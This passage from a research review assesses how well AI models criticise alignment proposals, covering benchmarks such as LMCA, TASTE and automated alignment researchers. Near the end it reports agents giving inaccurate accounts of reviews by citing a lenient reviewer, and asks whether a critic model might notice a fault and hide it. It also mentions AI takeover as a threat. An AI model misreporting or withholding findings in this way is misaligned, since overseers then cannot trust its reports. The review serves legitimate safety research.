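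Raters disagreed most often because they read the text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Vague critiques by models were particularly hard to rate. Some made a correct point but then added a sentence that showed no understanding of it, and raters couldn't agree on how much credit to give.

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three did not. One was over a critique of the position that only active interference by other people can make someone unfree, so poverty cannot. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government removed at birth. According to the critique, if the second person isn't free to walk, it is strange to call the first one free. The experts gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how strange they found it to call the first person free.

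Another example was a proposal to move households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account. A builder can often answer an obvious objection in the same way, by saying they had already accepted the drawback.

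The six raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, which is encouraging. But they had all chosen to work on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent published scores. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it doesn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself.

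As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The researchers put the practical maximum at about 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and they expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on it because experts' ratings are noisy. The maximum of 91 assumes that score and full marks on the other two tests. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, collaborated on the index and employs two of its six authors. The index's website adds new models as they come out, so a later model may already have passed 73.6.

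The total combines LMCA with two other tests, so it doesn't isolate skill at judging objections. Opus 5's LMCA score is at least 56, which is what it would be if the model had full marks on both other tests. The decision theory questions add little information about the best models, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

Leniency also has little effect on a model's LMCA score. Epoch AI, which republishes the score, describes it as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. If the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the correlation is perfect and the model scores 100, even though it gave full marks to a critique the experts rated 0.6. A model could therefore do well on LMCA and still accept far too many objections, as Opus 4.5 did in the Counterexample Game.

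The index's main limitation is that it measures how well models judge objections, not how well they make them. A model might recognise the human simulator as a serious problem for the diamond proposal without being able to think of it itself. To test how well models make objections, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of other critiques of the same position. They say these ratings are fairly accurate. They have not yet added such a test to the index but hope to.

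Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to begin reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. A model at the ceiling would agree with these experts about as well as they agree with each other, but it could still share their mistakes.

### Training a stricter judge

If models are too generous to weak objections, training on expert ratings might correct this. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, reports an attempt with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size. The model reads a position and a critique and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, the rating is 7.

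A model trained on that average alone could produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes. The researchers therefore trained it to concentrate its probability around the expert's rating, giving some to nearby digits. Including nearby digits also suits the data, since the experts' own ratings are uncertain by a digit or so.

The clearest improvement was on junk critiques, meaning those the expert rated 0.1 or lower. The results below come from one of five splits of LMCA into training and test critiques.

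| Junk critiques written by | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Untrained model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model gave near-perfect ratings to about 17 of the 58 worthless model-written critiques. The trained model gave none of them such a rating, though with only 58 cases its true rate could still be around 5%. The trained model might simply rate everything lower, which would give the same result. Its training also made ratings of 0.9 or more harder to reach, since they require nearly all the probability to be on the top digits.

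The ranking test gives better evidence because lowering every rating by the same amount does not change its result. The trained model ranked critiques better than the untrained one in all five divisions of the data, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training helped further in the one division where the researchers tried it. The loss there fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the usual three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve. The twelve-pass run used only 262 rated critiques.

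The untrained model may have overrated so much junk, especially junk written by models, because it mistook fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the researchers used automated judges to select some of LMCA's model-written critiques, including some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The junk in the dataset is therefore more likely than usual to fool a model. The researchers think this effect is fairly weak, since nobody selected the critiques to fool this particular Qwen model, but it means that the 29% may be too high for ordinary model-written critiques.

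The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to see whether it had merely learned to distrust a certain style. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it hadn't just memorised particular phrases. Rewording had also hardly changed the untrained model's ratings, which is some evidence that the wording wasn't why those ratings were too generous. Results were mixed on critiques translated into Mandarin, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. Longer training might help in those two, but the researchers tried it only in a division where the trained model was already ahead. The loss on translated critiques in that division fell from 0.084 to 0.055.

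The researchers accept that a model could still rely on superficial features that remain after rewording. For instance, a judge that had learned to distrust generic objections would do well on LMCA, but might reject a generic-sounding objection that is correct.

They next propose using such a judge as the reward when training a model to write better critiques, much as CriticGPT was trained with a reward model. They expect the critic to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The trained judge has so far been tested only on critiques from the existing dataset, none of which were written by a model trained to score well with it.

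## Evidence from alignment research itself, and what the other results can show about it

There appears to be no published test in which models criticise alignment proposals and experts score the criticisms. LMCA includes few positions on AI safety, and its published scores measure how well models judge objections, not how well they make them.

In December 2023 the website AI-Plans.com held a contest in which people wrote critiques of published alignment plans. According to *Review of alignment plan critiques*, judges read the entries without knowing who had written them, and their collective feedback decided the prizes. Adding model-written critiques to such a contest without telling the judges would give a first direct measurement of how well models criticise alignment plans.

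Some researchers already use models in this role. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that casts Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert critic of alignment experiments. Another model reads a short research proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Opus criticises the plan to help train that model, which could pick up Opus's blind spots. The prompt instructs Opus to be "reasonably suspicious", but that doesn't show that its objections are valid.

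First-hand accounts go out of date quickly. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay from the time of Claude 3, reports that models were useful for code, because the writer could keep pointing out problems until the program worked, but produced "garbage" on technical safety work. The writer had mostly used models older than Claude 3, so the account is now mainly of historical interest.

### Choosing between safety proposals

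In the closest thing to a direct test, models judge which of two proposals is better. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 motivating questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety protocol's designers had never thought to test.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. The model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

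Researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. No other model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than chance.

Even the 60% could be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Guessing on 92 pairs typically scores within about 5 points of 50%, but the best of 19 guessers would be expected to reach roughly 60%. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer is better evidence of skill. The model improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately.

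Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On such pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

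The researchers' disagreements matter to anyone who wants experts to score a breaker's objections. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions to find out why. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not settle a disagreement about how future AIs will behave.

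LMCA's raters, who judged single objections, seem to have agreed with each other more than the TASTE researchers, who judged whole proposals. Experts may find it easier to agree on whether an objection is right than on which proposal is better, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different people and measures.

### Alignment work that a benchmark can score

Models do much better on alignment problems that an experiment can settle. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and hiding uncertainty.

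Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

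(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For example, closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 43%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero, so an agent can't neglect any benchmark.

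For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison heavily favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the human researchers supplied only 30 ideas across all seven failures. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison.

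A benchmark also catches only the faults it is sensitive to. Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass a check designed to catch only a collapse. A good breaker would have objected that if the scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand tries.

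The agents in this study were builders, but one part of the evaluation put a model in something like the breaker's role. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the auditor in a tool called Petri, invented new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and judged the worst thing the trained model did. The auditor didn't have to argue that a scenario would cause a failure, because running the trained model showed what happened. A breaker attacking a proposal for AI that doesn't exist yet can't run that test. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind the diamond example. They consider that problem hard to supervise, and warn that their results may not extend to such research.

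### Papers that the agents' own reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, and the original authors graded the agents' work. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was about how to detect when data has shifted away from what a model for tabular data can handle.

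Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and more for computing. It did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the experts scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the study of shifted data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

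A reviewing agent saw only the agents' finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms. For instance, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work, and that the personality traits in the other study looked hand-picked.

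But these serious objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agent writing the paper gave them all similar weight. It usually narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of changing the experiment, as it needed to. It might have helped if the breaker had put the fatal objection first.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewing agent recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were poor. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

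METR, which evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. Its Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026 and draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cooper and colleagues quote one of its section headings, "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts".

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, information from the companies and public reports. The models METR assessed have since been superseded, but newer models did little better than chance on TASTE, so at least one kind of judgement still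 seems weak.

### The case for and against carry-over

Direct evidence is scarce, so any estimate of how well models criticise alignment proposals depends heavily on whether skill at finding errors in mathematics and code carries over. One reason to expect this is that the tasks overlap. Cooper and colleagues distinguish conceptual questions from mathematical and empirical ones, but note that many important areas mix them. For example, arguments about voting systems are partly conceptual, but whether a set of voting rules contradicts itself is a mathematical question. Many objections to alignment proposals also mix conceptual and mathematical questions. Christiano's first objection to imitative generalization assumed an impossible simulation, and a model that is good at mathematics might well have detected this.

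A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that he had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. If the commenter is right, AI companies have a commercial reason to train models to think about what an experiment really measured, and alignment research would benefit.

Another argument for a single general reasoning skill is that scores on different tests have risen together. Since late 2024, models have improved at judging conceptual arguments while also improving rapidly at mathematics and code. But any two abilities that improve with each new generation of models will appear to rise together, even if companies train them separately. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, because it would show whether those that are better at mathematics are also better at judging objections. Among current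 models, Claude Opus 5 has the top score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scores close to chance on TASTE. Because the margin of error on TASTE is about 10 points, this doesn't refute a general skill, but it gives little support for one.

The main argument against carry-over is that training depends on reliable feedback. Cooper and colleagues say this is why models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. Their earlier finding that reasoning modes made little difference on LMCA supports this, although they tested models from 2025.

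Carlsmith restates a stronger version of this argument, made by one of his critics. Developers can train a model by penalising its failures, but they can't penalise the failure that matters most, AIs taking over, because by then it would be too late. The critic therefore expects current training methods to work for many tasks but not for alignment. This argument is more persuasive about training an AI to be trustworthy than about training one to find flaws in proposals, because experts can score an objection without waiting for a catastrophe.

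Their scores may be wrong, though. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that researchers can't directly measure whether a highly advanced AI is aligned by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes such as honesty. It is hard to judge whether a substitute is good enough. If experts consistently misjudge this, a model trained on their ratings will learn the same mistake, and its closer agreement with them will look like progress.

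Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and thinks a huge amount of such work could help to automate conceptual alignment research safely. This plan doesn't require skills to carry over to conceptual work by themselves. Chen and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the checkable research can be automated. To help with the conceptual research, some of that work would have to produce better ways to train or check conceptual reasoning, which improving benchmark scores doesn't do. In the comments, Carlsmith agrees that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

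### What might carry over, skill by skill

A breaker's four skills probably don't carry over equally well. Proposing a failing case is among the more promising, because a model can propose many candidates without a checker. The refutations of open conjectures show that a model can sometimes find a case that specialists missed. Those conjectures were precise, however, and when Claude Opus 4.5 attacked informal definitions in the Counterexample Game, human raters accepted only about a third of its counterexamples. METR's finding about adversaries is also discouraging, because although the human simulator isn't exactly an adversary, thinking of it requires the breaker to imagine how a system could satisfy the training process without doing what the builder wants.

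Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that the agents could generate reasonable hypotheses, since their initial ideas were close to the ones the experts had started with. The agents were much less inventive once those ideas had failed.

Skill at checking cases should carry over to the parts of alignment research that involve calculation or logic. When one of the agents in that study got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. But the same agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals. An objection to an alignment proposal often requires both logic and empirical judgement. A model might correctly show that a bad reporter would get a perfect training score, then wrongly assume that training could produce such a reporter.

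The evidence on how well models judge centrality is mostly unfavourable, and it comes from several fields. GPT-5.5 treated minor omissions in proofs as fatal, the AI reviewer at AAAI overemphasised small issues, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't act on the objections that mattered most. Models show this weakness even in fields with clear standards, so they probably also have it in alignment research, which has no clear standards. However, LMCA's overall ratings take centrality into account, and models are steadily getting better at matching them. Models may be better at rating an objection they are given than at deciding which of their own objections to emphasise.

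Almost nothing is known about whether models can recognise when no valid objection to an alignment proposal is left. The reviewing agent never accepted a paper, but another tool the agents used, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. Neither result shows how these reviewers would judge sound work. Testing that would require sound proposals, and nobody has one for the diamond problem. Researchers could instead test models on narrower claims whose answers they can prove, such as whether a method works under stated assumptions.

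### Objections the model may remember

The diamond proposal would make a poor test of a model, although it is a natural example to try. It has been public since 2021, together with the human simulator and several later rounds of repairs and counterexamples, and current models have very probably seen this material or discussions of it in training. A model that names the human simulator may therefore be recalling the answer, even if the proposal has been reworded.

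Recalling known objections is still useful, because a builder may have overlooked one. But the plan to hand alignment research to AI agents depends on breakers that can criticise new methods, and a model that is excellent at recall could be poor at this.

A model can also remember an objection that doesn't apply to the proposal it is criticising. For example, it might raise the human simulator against the builder's repaired proposal, which already deals with it. That repair is public too, so a test would need a new variation in which a well-known objection no longer works but a different one does.

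Unpublished work is the safest choice. Kirgis and colleagues used it partly because their agents could search the web as well as remember what they had read. The proposals in TASTE were also new, although Opus 4.6 wrote them using questions from existing human proposals. Baig and colleagues share the test only on request, which should help keep the researchers' preferences out of future training data.

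### Whether a critic holds back

A critic might also notice a fault and leave it out or play it down. There is little evidence about this on critique tasks. OpenAI's experiments with critic models didn't settle whether the models notice faults that they don't report. AAAI's reviewing system omitted some faults that one of its stages had found, but this could simply be poor selection.

The reviewing agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected every version of the paper, so it showed no sign of leniency. However, it had no part in writing the paper and saw only the finished document.

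The problem came later, when the agents reported the criticism. Both gave too much weight to the one lenient reviewer and cited its recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been much less favourable. Researchers who use agents this way should read the original objections themselves.
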